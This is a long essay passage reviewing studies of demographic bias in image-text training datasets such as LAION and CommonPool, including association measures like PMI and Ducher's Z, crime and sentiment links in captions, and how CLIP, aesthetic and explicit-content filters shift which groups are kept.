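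A country with more images doesn't always have more varied ones. Basu and colleagues estimated how many distinct kinds of image each country had and found only a moderate correlation with the number of images (0.54 in Re-LAION). Norway had more images than Mexico but less variety, because so many of Norway's images showed mountains, bridges and other scenery.

### What "balanced" could mean

Calling a dataset unbalanced requires a baseline. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues compare their results with equal shares for every group, which is one sixth for each of six racial groups. Equal shares make sense for a classifier that has to work well for everyone, since it needs enough examples of each group. But they depend on how the categories are drawn. South Asia has about three times as many people as Latin America, yet each would get the same share. FairFace sorts people into nine age groups,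 so equal shares would require as many children under three as people in their thirties.

World population is another possible baseline. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) uses it to judge faces produced by eight image generators. This baseline suits a generator asked for "a person", if the aim is to reflect who lives in the world. Its gender split is almost equal, so the surplus of men is an imbalance whether the target is world population or equal shares. The concentration on young adults looks less extreme against this baseline than against equal shares, because about three in ten people in the world are between 20 and 39.

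A dataset could also aim to match the population of internet users. This would be a lower standard, because internet access is unequal, but Re-LAION does not meet it either. In the study by Basu and colleagues, the correlation between a country's number of images and its number of internet users was 0.34, far below the correlation with the size of its economy. The English-speaking population might be a fairer standard for English captions. Some of the gaps for South America would be acceptable by that standard, but fewer of those for Nigeria or India.

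For objects, Basu and colleagues compared the images with real-world statistics, such as the number of hotels in each country. They called a country underrepresented if its share of the images was less than two thirds of its share of the real objects, and overrepresented if it was more than one and a half times that share. On average across eight kinds of object, 34 percent of countries were underrepresented and 32 percent overrepresented. The United States was consistently overrepresented, while Haiti, Cambodia and Zimbabwe were often underrepresented.

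Dominguez-Catena and colleagues acknowledge that no single mix is best for every use and that equal shares may not produce the fairest model. An audit can avoid much of the dispute over the right mix by publishing its counts, including those for unlabelled people, so that readers can compare them with a baseline of their choice. All these counts describe datasets after automatic filtering, which can remove pictures of some groups more often than pictures of others.

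### Should auditors label race from appearance?

Race is a social category with no basis in genetic variation, and the labels that audits use mix skin colour ("Black"), region ("East Asian") and ethnicity ("Latino"). A person of mixed descent has to be given one of these labels or marked "unclear". Critics worry that publishing millions of such labels makes arbitrary categories look like facts, and that later researchers will treat them as normal. The labels could also help someone build surveillance tools. Gender labels raise similar problems. They can misgender people, and a choice between "male" and "female" leaves out non-binary people.

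Girrbach and colleagues accept most of this criticism. They reply that people still perceive race and treat one another accordingly, and that models trained on these images already show racial bias. Researchers cannot trace that bias to the data without labels for the visual cues that people associate with race. They say that their labels describe those cues, not anyone's identity, and that they use the labels only for group statistics. They argue that appearance gives too little information to label people as non-binary, and concede that leaving non-binary people out adds to their erasure from AI datasets.

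This is a good argument for counting. A model learns from how people look in its training images, so perceived race is the right measure for explaining its behaviour, though it would be the wrong one for a census. The argument is weaker for publishing a label for every person, since most readers would need only the overall percentages. Girrbach and colleagues release their gender and race labels, and the classifiers that produced them, only on request and under terms that rule out surveillance and commercial profiling. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues provide the image links for their 79,902 faces and the estimated gender, race, age and emotion of each one. This makes it easier for other researchers to check their results, but anyone with the file can also look up a photograph and see which race a classifier assigned to the person in it.

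## Measuring which people are pictured with which words and emotions

A dataset can have as many women as men and still stereotype both, for example if nearly all the women are smiling and nearly all the men are scowling. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*, call uneven group sizes representational bias and uneven pairings like these stereotypical bias. They measured both in 20 collections of faces for training emotion-recognition software. Collections from the web had a more even mix of ages and races than collections from laboratories, but stronger links between gender and emotion. Laboratories mostly avoid such links because they usually ask every volunteer to pose every emotion.

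Changing the sizes of the groups in a dataset doesn't change which words or emotions they are paired with. *Biased Heritage* (2025) skewed only the group sizes in its experiments, and the measures of stereotyping did not change.

### Three measures of a link

Suppose every image in a dataset shows one person, 60 percent of the people are men, 5 percent of the images show someone angry, and 4 percent show an angry man. If anger were unrelated to gender, angry men would make up 3 percent of the images (0.60 × 0.05).

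The relative change in share compares men's share of the angry people with their share of everyone:

$$\frac{0.04/0.05}{0.60}-1=\frac{0.80}{0.60}-1\approx +33\%$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the actual frequency of a pair divided by its expected frequency:

$$\mathrm{PMI}=\ln\frac{0.04}{0.60\times 0.05}=\ln 1.33\approx 0.29$$

A PMI of 0 means no link. Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, trace the measure to a 1990 method for finding associated words, like "doctor" and "nurse". PMI contains the same information as the relative change, since PMI is the logarithm of 1.33 and the relative change is 1.33 minus 1.

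Ducher's Z, which biologists first used to relate blood pressure to heart rate in rats, divides the excess by the largest excess possible. Angry men could make up at most 5 percent of the images, if every angry person were a man:

$$Z=\frac{0.04-0.03}{0.05-0.03}=0.5$$

For a pair that is rarer than expected, Z divides the shortfall by the largest possible shortfall. Z therefore lies between −1 and 1.

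| Measure | Men and anger | Women and anger |
|---|---|---|
| Relative change in share | +33% | −50% |
| PMI | 0.29 | −0.69 |
| Ducher's Z | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The relative change and PMI depend heavily on the size of the group. Men's share starts at 60 percent here, so it can rise by at most 67 percent before reaching 100, while the share of a group that starts at 3 percent could grow 33-fold. PMI also gives its highest scores to rare words, where one or two images can make a large difference. Aka and colleagues ranked the labels in Open Images by how strongly they were associated with women. PMI put "Dido Flip", a hairstyle with 140 images, near the top, while a plain difference in rates favoured labels like "Beauty" and "Happiness", each with more than 100,000 images.

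Aka and colleagues recommend a normalised version of PMI that finds both rare and common labels, but its scale is uneven. In one emotion dataset, people aged 70 or over never appeared with disgust and hardly ever with fear. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues report that normalised PMI scored these two gaps at −1 and −0.22, while Z scored them at −1 and −0.9. They prefer Z because it is easier to interpret. But a small group can appear with a word three times as often as expected and still get a Z near 0, because the group accounts for only a small share of the word's uses.

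### Crime words in LAION-400M

Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions of LAION-400M for 63 words related to crime, such as "murderer", "fraud" and "arrest". They used their classifiers' labels for perceived gender and race to compare the people in the matching images with those in the whole dataset, leaving out unclear and mixed cases.

| Group | Change in share among images with crime words |
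|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

The racial link is not necessarily stronger than the gender link, even though the Middle Eastern figure is by far the largest. If men's share starts at 55 percent, a 57 percent increase raises it to 86 percent and leaves women with 14 percent. An image of men is then about five times as likely as an image of women to have a crime word. An image of Middle Eastern people is about four times as likely as an image of White people to have one (3.06/0.78), and an image of Black people is about twice as likely (1.51/0.78).

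The difference between the two links would be even larger with Ducher's Z. It would be about 0.7 for men, but only 0.06 for Middle Eastern people if their starting share was 3 percent of those with a race label. That share can't have been much higher, because the gains and losses of all the groups have to cancel out, which is impossible if it was above roughly 5 percent. White people would still be the largest group in the images with crime words, at about 44 percent.

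The relative change is therefore the right measure of what a model might learn about Middle Eastern people, but the shares themselves are needed to assess whom it might draw when given the word "criminal".

### Victims, police officers and actors

A caption describes a whole image, so when it mentions crime, the person pictured need not be the criminal. They may be a victim, a detective, a lawyer who won an acquittal, or an actor in a gangster film. Leaving out images with both men and women prevents some mix-ups, but a picture of a male police officer still counts towards the link between men and crime.

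Some words on the list often have nothing to do with crime. Girrbach and colleagues dropped words that do not clearly refer to crime, such as "insane", but kept "battery", "warrant", "suspect" and "conviction". An advertisement showing a man with a phone battery would therefore count as related to crime.

A few badly chosen words can't explain the result for men, however. Of the 59 crime words that occur at least 100 times in the captions, all except "felony" are more common with images of men than with images of women. But most of the 42 personality traits that Girrbach and colleagues checked are also more common with images of men, so part of the 57 percent may have little to do with crime. Perhaps captions that describe what someone is like or does more often accompany pictures of men, while pictures of women more often come from shops and fashion pages. Comparing crime words with other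 words for what people do, rather than with the whole dataset, would show how much of the link is specific to crime.

To avoid the problem of whole-image descriptions, Girrbach and colleagues also had a vision-language model describe each detected person separately, marked with a red frame. Crime words appeared in only 0.1 to 0.3 percent of these descriptions, but were nearly three times as common for men as for women and twice as common for Middle Eastern as for White people. Both gaps are in the same direction as in the original captions, but smaller. The model may have added its own stereotypes, and Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge that its bias is difficult to separate from the data's.

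The most useful check would be simply to read a few hundred of the original captions for each group and record whether the person is a suspect, a victim, an official or an actor. If most of the Middle Eastern people were victims of bombings, the 206 percent would still reflect a skewed picture of the region, but it would not mean that the captions describe them as criminals.

### Positive and negative captions

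Girrbach and colleagues also scored the captions with VADER, a program that uses a dictionary of positive and negative words to rate each text from −1 to 1. They left out captions that scored exactly 0.

Among the remaining captions, 33 percent of those for images of men were negative, compared with 21 percent for images of women. The average sentiment score was 0.06 for men and 0.12 for women. Middle Eastern people had the highest share of negative captions, 40 percent, and the lowest average score, 0.03. White and Southeast Asian people had the highest averages, about 0.11. The difference between men and women was also confirmed with a trained sentiment classifier.

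The crime and sentiment results are only partly independent evidence. A sentiment dictionary like VADER's counts words such as "murderer" as negative, so some of the same captions probably produce both.

A positive VADER score doesn't mean that a caption is respectful, either. Girrbach and colleagues computed the Hate Content Rate for all of LAION-400M and found higher rates of hateful, targeted and aggressive text in captions of women than in captions of men. Many of the captions with high hate scores were pornographic, and such captions can contain many admiring words, which VADER counts as positive. An audit that used only one of these tools would reach a misleading conclusion about which gender is treated worse in the captions.

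### Topics for each group

The researchers chose in advance to study crime and sentiment. To find links they had not thought of, they applied sparse autoencoders to the roughly 200 million descriptions of individual people.

Another model first turned each description into a vector. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to rebuild such vectors from a large set of patterns, using only a few (here 20 or 32) for each vector. This limit makes each pattern tend to capture something that recurs in many descriptions, such as playing basketball. Girrbach and colleagues named the patterns from a list of 2,392 topics, counted how often each pattern occurred for each group, and ranked the topics by PMI. They combined the results of 24 autoencoders because a single one might produce flukes.

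The highest-ranked topics for Middle Eastern men included Islam, weapons and the military. For Black men they included basketball, American football and assault. South Asian men were linked to cricket and the sport of kabaddi, Southeast Asian women to markets, fruit and vegetables, and White women to beauty pageants, pregnancy and flowers. Girrbach and colleagues argue that general topics like pregnancy and ageing are typical of White people because White people are the default in the dataset. They also object that the topics portray the Middle East as a war zone and Southeast Asia as underdeveloped.

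Some of these links are partly circular. The race classifier was trained on images whose captions named countries or regions, so it may have learned to use a headscarf or traditional dress as a clue. It would then label more people in Islamic dress as Middle Eastern, which would itself create a link between that label and Islam.

The topic names also need checking. Girrbach and colleagues list "sports/gymnastics" for Black women in their summary table. The full list has "curling", "hoop (rhythmic gymnastics)" and "rings (artistic gymnastics)", which more likely come from descriptions of curly hair, hoop earrings and rings. "Desserts", listed for Middle Eastern men, is probably a mismatch for "deserts". The researchers caught one such error, in which the programming language Java appeared for Southeast Asians because of the island. They could not explain why "volcanic eruption" ranked high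 for Black women. The method is useful for finding topics to investigate, but someone has to read the underlying descriptions before treating a topic as a stereotype.

### Anger and happiness in LAION-5B

For their audit of Re-LAION-5B, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues ran an emotion classifier on the 79,902 faces they had collected and used Ducher's Z to compare emotion, gender, age and race.

| Pair | Ducher's Z | 95 percent interval |
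|---|---|---|
| Men and anger | 0.42 | 0.40 to 0.43 |
| Women and happiness | 0.19 | 0.18 to 0.20 |
| Women and ages 20 to 29 | 0.35 | 0.34 to 0.35 |
| Women and Middle Eastern | −0.32 | −0.34 to −0.30 |

These figures use the gender, age and race labels from FairFace, which classified about 59 percent of the faces as male. Given that share, a Z of 0.42 means that about 76 percent of the angry faces were male. About half of the happy faces were female, although women made up only 41 percent of all faces. Just counting happy men and happy women would therefore have shown almost no difference and missed the link between women and happiness.

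The −0.32 means that the sample had 32 percent fewer Middle Eastern women than it would have if gender and race were unrelated. This could affect the crime result, because a group with a larger share of men should have more crime words for that reason alone. But the effect is too small to explain much of the result. The same shortage of Middle Eastern women in LAION-400M would raise the group's rate of crime words by only about 18 percent, compared with the 206 percent in the audit.

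Age could also explain some of the link between men and anger. People under 30 were underrepresented among the angry faces, and women in the dataset tended to be younger than men. The links between emotion and race were weaker and often depended on which classifier supplied the race labels.

### Can the emotion classifier be trusted?

The narrow intervals in the table account only for sampling error, not for the emotion classifier's mistakes. The classifier is right just 66.4 percent of the time on the test images of AffectNet, a large collection of faces from the web. Random mistakes would mostly make the links look weaker than they are, but mistakes that follow a stereotype could create links that aren't there.

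Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, found signs of such mistakes in AffectNet itself. They used software to detect raised cheeks and raised lip corners, which together define a happy face. When both were present, AffectNet's annotators had labelled 86.0 percent of the women and 77.8 percent of the men happy. When only the lip corners were raised, the figures were 72.5 and 60.8 percent. Men were more likely than women to be labelled angry for the same facial movements.

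A classifier can learn this pattern. Chen and Joo trained one on another web collection and tested it on laboratory photographs in which equal shares of men and women were happy. It labeled 39.2 percent of the women and 33.4 percent of the men as happy. After they evened out the training labels, the gap almost vanished.

Their estimate of the labellers' bias may be somewhat too high. The software that detects muscle movements makes errors, and if women in web photographs smile more broadly, some of that difference will remain even between faces that the software scores alike. But psychologists have found the same bias using other methods, so it is probably not just an artefact.

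The labelling bias seems too small to explain the whole link between women and happiness in LAION-5B. Women's faces in that dataset were about one and a half times as likely as men's to be classified as happy. In AffectNet, labellers were only 11 to 19 percent more likely to call a woman happy than a man when the lip corners were raised. Unless the classifier greatly amplifies the bias in its training labels, the women pictured in LAION-5B probably do smile more often than the men. Applying the muscle detector from Chen and Joo's method directly to the LAION faces could settle the question.

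### Do the links record the world?

Some links between groups of people and words in a dataset reflect facts about the world. Most people convicted of violent crimes are men, and cricket is popular in South Asia. A collection of genuine photographs with accurate captions would contain both links, and an auditor who called them errors would be asking for a dataset that misrepresents the facts.

This defence is weaker for the link between Middle Eastern people and crime. Girrbach and colleagues note that images of people who look Middle Eastern often show armed conflict. LAION-400M's captions are mainly in English, so many of these images probably come from English-language reporting on wars and terrorism. Even if each report is accurate, together they can give a distorted picture, because newspapers rarely publish photographs of everyday life in the region.

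A shortage of ordinary pictures can produce the same association as a surplus of pictures about crime. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images of a group, and 1 percent have crime words in their captions. Adding 30,000 ordinary images would cut that share to 0.25 percent without removing any news photographs. Deleting the news photographs would also lower the share, but it would remove true information and leave the group with even fewer images.

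The usual reply to the defence is that a model learns the links whatever their origin. It trains on images and captions, without information about whether the press covers one region mainly for its wars. Even an accurate statistic about a group can be harmful when a system applies it to a person who has done nothing to fit it. This is a good reason to measure links without first deciding who is to blame, but it doesn't show how strong a link must be before it matters.

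Dominguez-Catena and colleagues tested this in their study of emotion datasets by training classifiers on altered versions of AffectNet. Removing women from the entire training set had a fairly mild effect. Removing them only from the happy faces, while keeping the other emotions balanced, had a much larger effect, and the classifier recognised fewer than 40 percent of happy women. It recognised over 85 percent once women made up more than about a tenth of the happy faces. Women make up about a quarter of the angry faces in the LAION-5B sample, so the link between anger and men would be mild by this standard. But CLIP and image generators have a much more complex task than choosing among seven expressions, and they may be sensitive to weaker links.

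## What automatic filters remove and whom they exclude

Every pair in LAION-400M had to reach a CLIP score of 0.3, so the mix of people and captions in the dataset depends partly on what that rule removed. In 2021, Birhane and colleagues gave two examples of how the rule could go wrong. The portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins passed only with a caption that falsely called her a "housewife". Barack Obama's official portrait from 2012 scored below 0.3 with a caption about a former president and above 0.3 with one about an "illegal president" born in Kenya.

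Birhane and colleagues called these invented examples corner cases and argued that what matters is how easy they were to produce. They also pointed to OpenAI's own demonstration of CLIP, in which some sample pictures score below 0.3 with reasonably accurate captions.

The astronaut example is weak evidence of sexism. Its two captions differ in several words, and the false one correctly mentions a smile and an orange jumpsuit. Those details may have raised its score by more than "housewife" lowered it. A fairer test would compare captions that differ only in "housewife" and "astronaut".

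OpenAI's early tests also found that CLIP's errors depended on who was in the picture. According to Birhane and colleagues, CLIP sorted photographs of Black people into categories such as "gorilla", "thief" or "criminal" about 14 percent of the time. CLIP had to choose from a list that included those words, whereas a filter only scores the caption that a web page already has, so the test could not predict which groups a filter would remove.

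### Men, women and the CLIP filter

In 2024, Hong and colleagues applied DataComp's standard CLIP filter to a version of CommonPool with 12.8 million pairs and kept the 30 percent with the highest scores, or 3.84 million. They then computed pass rates for many groups, meaning the percentage of each group's pairs that the filter keeps. If a group is already underrepresented and has a lower pass rate than larger groups, filtering makes the shortage worse, which Hong and colleagues call exclusion amplification.

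To compare men and women, they ran Amazon's face-recognition software on 100,000 images and used the roughly 11,000 with exactly one face. Before filtering, the sample had 42.1 percent more faces labelled male than female. After filtering, it had 63.9 percent more. With r<sub>m</sub> and r<sub>w</sub> as the pass rates for men and women, the new ratio of men to women is

$$1.421\times\frac{r_m}{r_w}=1.639$$

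Men's pass rate was therefore 1.15 times women's. The rates differed by 3.8 percentage points, so they must have been about 28.6 percent for men and 24.8 percent for women. Men's share of the faces rose from 58.7 to 62.1 percent, which looks smaller than a rise from 42.1 to 63.9 but describes the same change. The gap in pass rates is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95 percent interval runs from about 2.1 to 5.5 points.

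Among faces that the software placed under 20, girls were more common than boys and passed the filter more often, but from age 20 upwards, men were more common and passed more often. The audit of faces in Re-LAION-5B found a similar surplus of young women and older men, and CLIP filtering may have contributed to it.

Very small differences in CLIP scores can produce gaps of this size because so many pairs score close to the threshold. In *Models All The Way Down*, an investigation for the research project Knowing Machines, Buschek and Thorp report that raising LAION-5B's cut-off by 0.01 would have removed 937 million pairs, or 16 percent of the dataset. A group whose scores were all 0.01 lower would also lose about 16 percent of its pairs. Women's faces passed 13 percent less often than men's in CommonPool, so if scores there have a similar spread, an average difference of less than 0.01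 could explain the whole gap, compared with the 0.03 difference between the astronaut's two captions.

### Identity words in captions

Captions with the word "woman" or "women" passed 61 percent of the time, about twice the average, even though women's faces passed less often than men's. Both can be true because most captions of women don't contain either word. Those that do are in English and name something visible in the image, and both features probably raise the score.

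Among identity words, Hong and colleagues found the lowest pass rates for "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual", "transgender" and "homosexual". This resembles what earlier researchers found for a blocklist that removes web pages with forbidden words, although CLIP is not a detector of offensive text. One likely reason is that sexual orientation is seldom visible in a photograph, so a true caption that mentions it may still match the image poorly by CLIP's measure.

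They also looked for words whose pass rates depended on whether the caption mentioned women or men. "Queen", "girl" and "valentines" passed more often with words for women, while "technology", "career" and "person" passed more often with words for men. Hong and colleagues interpret this as a preference for stereotypical captions. The same list for men includes "Texas" and "comfortable", though, which suggests that some entries are there by chance. A word needed only 100 captions to qualify. If 50 of those mentioned women and 50 mentioned men, the standard error of the difference could be as high as

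$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{50}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{50}}=0.10$$

With 400 such words, chance alone would produce about 20 gaps of 20 points or more. The words for careers and technology fit a familiar stereotype, but the list needs to be tested on new data before anyone relies on individual entries.

### Languages, countries and websites

Language made a much larger difference than gender. English captions made up 35.5 percent of a random sample of 100,000 and had a pass rate of 48 percent. Since the filter keeps 30 percent overall, the pass rate for all other captions must have been about

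$$\frac{0.30-0.355\times0.48}{0.645}\approx0.20$$

English captions thus rose from 36 percent of the data to about 57 percent. Among the other common languages, Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the highest pass rates. This is expected, because OpenAI trained CLIP on English text, and these languages share the alphabet and many words with English.

Hong and colleagues suggest that the same problem affects LAION-2B-multi, the non-English part of LAION-5B. But LAION filtered those captions with a multilingual version of CLIP and a lower threshold, so the pass rates from CommonPool don't apply directly. The multilingual model may also produce uneven results, which would need a separate test.

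Pairs from non-Western websites also passed less often. Hong and colleagues found this pattern when they compared sites by the country ending of the web address and by server location. They also found it among news sites, where pairs from American and British outlets passed most often. Much of the gap comes from language, since the differences shrank when they repeated the analysis with English captions only. Some non-Western countries then had high pass rates, although many still had low ones.

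Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any type of website, 20 percentage points above the next category. Customers search these sites by keyword for pictures to buy, so the sites have a good reason to describe each image literally. Teachers Pay Teachers, where teachers sell worksheets to one another, also had an unusually high pass rate. Worksheets contain a lot of writing, and Buschek and Thorp found that the highest CLIP scores in LAION-5B mostly go to images that contain the words of their own captions. A filter meant to find good descriptions therefore also selects for images that their owners sell, including stock-photo thumbnails without watermarks.

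### Results for race

The results for race do not fit the pattern of exclusion amplification. Hong and colleagues assigned each face to a racial group by comparing its CLIP vector with those of 597 people in the Chicago Face Database, who had stated their own race. White faces made up 66.8 percent of the sample before filtering. Black faces had the highest pass rate, despite CLIP's earlier errors on photographs of Black people, followed by Latino, White and Asian faces. The rate was 35 percent for Black men and 29 percent for Black women. Filtering therefore narrowed the gap between the numbers of White and Black faces and widened the gap between White and Asian faces.

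Language could explain the low rate for Asian faces, because their captions are probably in Asian languages more often than those of other groups. Comparing only faces with English captions would test this. For Black men, one guess is that many of the pictures show athletes or musicians, with captions that name a sport or a famous person CLIP can recognise.

The labels are also uncertain. The method was right for 90.6 percent of the database photographs that Hong and colleagues set aside for testing, but for only 65 percent of those showing Latina women. Web photographs are more varied than the database portraits, so the error rate in CommonPool is probably higher. The labels also come from CLIP, so a quirk of CLIP could affect both a face's label and its chance of passing the filter.

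### What the pass rates say about causes

A difference in pass rates shows how the filter affected this dataset. Hong and colleagues stress that it doesn't prove CLIP would give a lower score to an otherwise identical pair from a different group. Pictures of one group may come more often from websites with careful alt text, and then even an unbiased measure of how well captions fit would keep more of them.

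The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. If the captions are worse, new captions could get the images past the filter. If CLIP scores equally good captions differently, the builder needs another filter. An experimenter could test this by having people write equally good captions for pictures of every group and comparing the scores. In either case, the filtered training data contains fewer pictures of the group.

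### Filters for sexual images

Filters that remove sexual images can also change the balance between men and women in a dataset. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company removed violent and sexual images from the training data of its image generator DALL-E 2. OpenAI set the filters to miss as few of these images as possible. The filters removed about 5 percent of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not break the company's rules.

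To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image generator, GLIDE, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the first version generated more men than women, and the second generated almost only men. OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14 percent and of "man" by 6 percent.

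This shift is fairly small. If the two words had started out equally common, "woman" would have dropped from 50 to about 48 percent of their combined uses (0.86/(0.86 + 0.94)). That seems too little to turn a mixed set of pictures into one showing almost only men. The filter may have removed a larger share of the pictures of women in offices than of pictures of women overall, or the model may have amplified the shift. The change may also be partly due to chance, since OpenAI doesn't report how many pictures it generated for the prompt "a ceo".

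OpenAI suspected two causes, that the web has more sexualised pictures of women than of men and that its own classifiers might be biased, and later repeated both in its *DALL·E 3 System Card*. In the test of LAION's pornography classifier, the classifier flagged harmless pictures of women far more often than those of men, which supports the second explanation, at least for LAION.

As a remedy, OpenAI gave more weight in training to the kinds of image that the filters had thinned out. It trained a classifier to guess whether an image x came from the full or the filtered dataset and used the ratio of the two probabilities as the image's weight:

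$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{full}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives an image an 80 percent chance of coming from the full dataset, its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4, which has the same effect as including the image four times. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak because a very accurate one would have learned the filter's exact rule instead of broad categories such as pictures of women.

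With these weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within about 1 percent of their original levels. Reweighting takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to label people by gender. But it only restores the balance of the original data, and the model trained on that data already drew more men as chief executives. The weights also can't restore the variety of the deleted images, because they only make the remaining ones appear more often in training.

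### The LAION-Aesthetics score

LAION also published selections of images that are supposed to look good, and Stability AI trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on them. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor uses an image's CLIP vector to estimate how people would rate the image from 1 to 10. LAION tried several versions and chose a simple linear one because its ranking looked best "in our subjective view", although some others predicted the ratings slightly more accurately.

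The ratings came from a small and unusual group of people. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced the 428,632 training images to three sources. About 60 percent were photographs from DPChallenge, an English-language contest site, with an average of 210 ratings each. Another 34 percent were AI-generated pictures, and 6 percent came from a collection of logos. Most images in the last two groups had only one rater, and 50 volunteers supplied 87.4 percent of the ratings for the AI-generated pictures. Buschek and Thorp looked up DPChallenge's 50 most active reviewers. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95 percent lived in the United States, Canada or Europe.

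Contest voters judged each photograph against a theme such as "skyscapes", so ratings from different themes aren't comparable. Photographs for unpleasant themes such as fear tended to get lower ratings. LAION averaged the votes for each photograph and ignored the themes, so the predictor may have learned to give gloomy subjects low scores even when the photographs are good.

Taylor and colleagues compared the captions of about 625,000 images that scored at least 6.5 with those of the 1.2 billion that scored at least 4.5. Words for women were more common in the top group than expected, and words for men and LGBTQ+ people were less common. "Woman" or "women" appeared in 15,706 of the top group's captions, "gay" in 102, "lesbian" in 20 and "non-binary" in none. Captions mentioning Christians, Hindus or Buddhists were more likely to reach the top group than those mentioning Jews or Muslims.

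They interpret these results as a "male gaze", the habit in Western art of showing women for men to look at. The counts are consistent with that interpretation but don't establish it. The top group also has more pictures from websites where artists and photographers show their work, such as DeviantArt and 500px. If captions on those sites mention women more often, a filter that gives professional-looking photographs higher scores would produce the same result. Comparing high- and low-scoring images from the same website would help distinguish the two explanations.

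Taylor and colleagues also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 reached 6.5, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the departments for Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. Taylor and colleagues describe this as an "imperial gaze", but the type of object explains much of it. Greek and Roman art, which is central to the Western tradition, also had no image above 6.5 and had the lowest median score of any department. Only one of 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts reached 6.5. Flat pictures apparently score higher than photographs of objects, and museums hold much of their African and ancient art as objects. If the 177 images had been spread evenly over the collection, about four would have come from the department for Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas.

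The evidence that the filter favors a narrow range of paintings is much stronger. Taylor and colleagues scored 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western art. Of the 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, a French painter of street scenes, 208 scored above 6.5, compared with one of Pablo Picasso's 762. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6.5. A generator trained on such a selection learns from many realistic city streets and very little abstract art.

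Some filters also raise the share of women, while others lower it. Filtering by aesthetics score raises the frequency of words for women, whereas OpenAI's filter for explicit images lowered it and the CLIP filter removes more women's faces than men's. A dataset put through several filters could therefore have about as many women as before but a narrower range of pictures of them.

### Training with less filtering

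The simplest alternative is to filter less. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, compared three sets of five billion English image-text pairs. One was filtered with CLIP, another with a classifier trained on unfiltered web data, and the third was a random sample. The CLIP-filtered set gave the best results on standard Western-centred tests, but both filtered sets did worse than the random one on tests with pictures from around the world. All three sets were in English, so language can't be the only reason filtering hurts non-Western content.

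This result also casts doubt on the usual argument for CLIP filtering. Gadre and colleagues showed that it raises accuracy on ImageNet and other standard tests, and dataset builders choose filters by such scores. If they instead measured performance on pictures from many countries, they might choose a different filter or none.

Wang and colleagues also collected 100 billion pairs in many languages. They removed harmful images and personal information but did not filter for quality or language. They then trained models on either the full collection or a random tenth of it, with the same amount of computing. These are the results for their largest model:

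| Test | Accuracy with 10 billion pairs | Accuracy with 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, naming the object | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| Dollar Street, naming the object | 51.4% | 52.6% |
| GeoDE, naming the object | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Dollar Street, guessing the location | 40.9% | 46.3% |
| GeoDE, guessing the country | 49.8% | 52.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the larger collection makes models more inclusive, and the gains on their culture tests as a group are statistically significant. But the biggest gains are in guessing where a picture was taken. On Dollar Street and GeoDE, which contain pictures of everyday objects from many countries, the models became only slightly better at naming the objects. Naming objects matters more than guessing locations to someone in Nairobi who wants a model to recognise a stove.

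The extra data did not reduce gender bias. The largest model ranked the label "male" above "female" for 85.0 percent of random ImageNet pictures when trained on 10 billion pairs, and for 86.6 percent when trained on 100 billion. Its associations between gender and occupation did not weaken either. Differences in accuracy between regions shrank. Differences between richer and poorer households shrank for two model sizes but grew slightly for the third.

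Less filtering also has drawbacks. Wang and colleagues' models did worse on ImageNet than comparable OpenCLIP models, partly because their training data was multilingual and lightly filtered. Few organisations can collect 100 billion image-text pairs, and outsiders can't audit Google's because it has not released them. A looser filter might also let more hateful captions into a public dataset, which is one possible reason LAION-2B-en has a higher rate of them.

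Wang and colleagues also tried showing the model more text in rare languages, which takes fewer resources. Bengali, Filipino, Hindi, Hebrew, Maori, Swahili and Telugu together made up 0.8 percent of the data, and the team raised each of them to 1 percent. Results improved considerably for these languages but worsened slightly for the more common ones. Maori started at about 0.001 percent, so each Maori pair now appears roughly a thousand times as often. Repeating pairs this much adds no new content and makes a model more likely to memorise individual images.

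### Balanced selection and other filters

MetaCLIP, a dataset from Meta, does not use CLIP scores. Its builders keep pairs whose captions contain an entry from a long list of words and phrases, and they limit the number of pairs for very common entries. The limit leaves more room for rare subjects, and the selection rule is easy to inspect. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) examined 131 CLIP models and measured how much more closely each model associates one group than another with pleasant words and pictures. They then estimated how this bias depends on the training data, using Google's CC12M collection as the baseline.

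| Training data | Method of selection | Bias relative to CC12M |
|---|---|---|
| DFN | Neural network trained to filter | +0.608 |
| CommonPool | Several simpler filters | +0.399 |
| DataComp | CLIP score and resemblance to ImageNet | +0.360 |
| OpenAI's dataset | List of phrases | +0.351 |
| LAION | CLIP threshold | +0.333 |
| MetaCLIP | List of phrases with limits | +0.314 |

MetaCLIP has the lowest figure of the six, but it is only 0.019 below LAION's, which is too small a difference to show that balanced selection reduces bias. DFN's high figure stands out more. Ghate and colleagues conclude that filters built for high accuracy make social bias worse.

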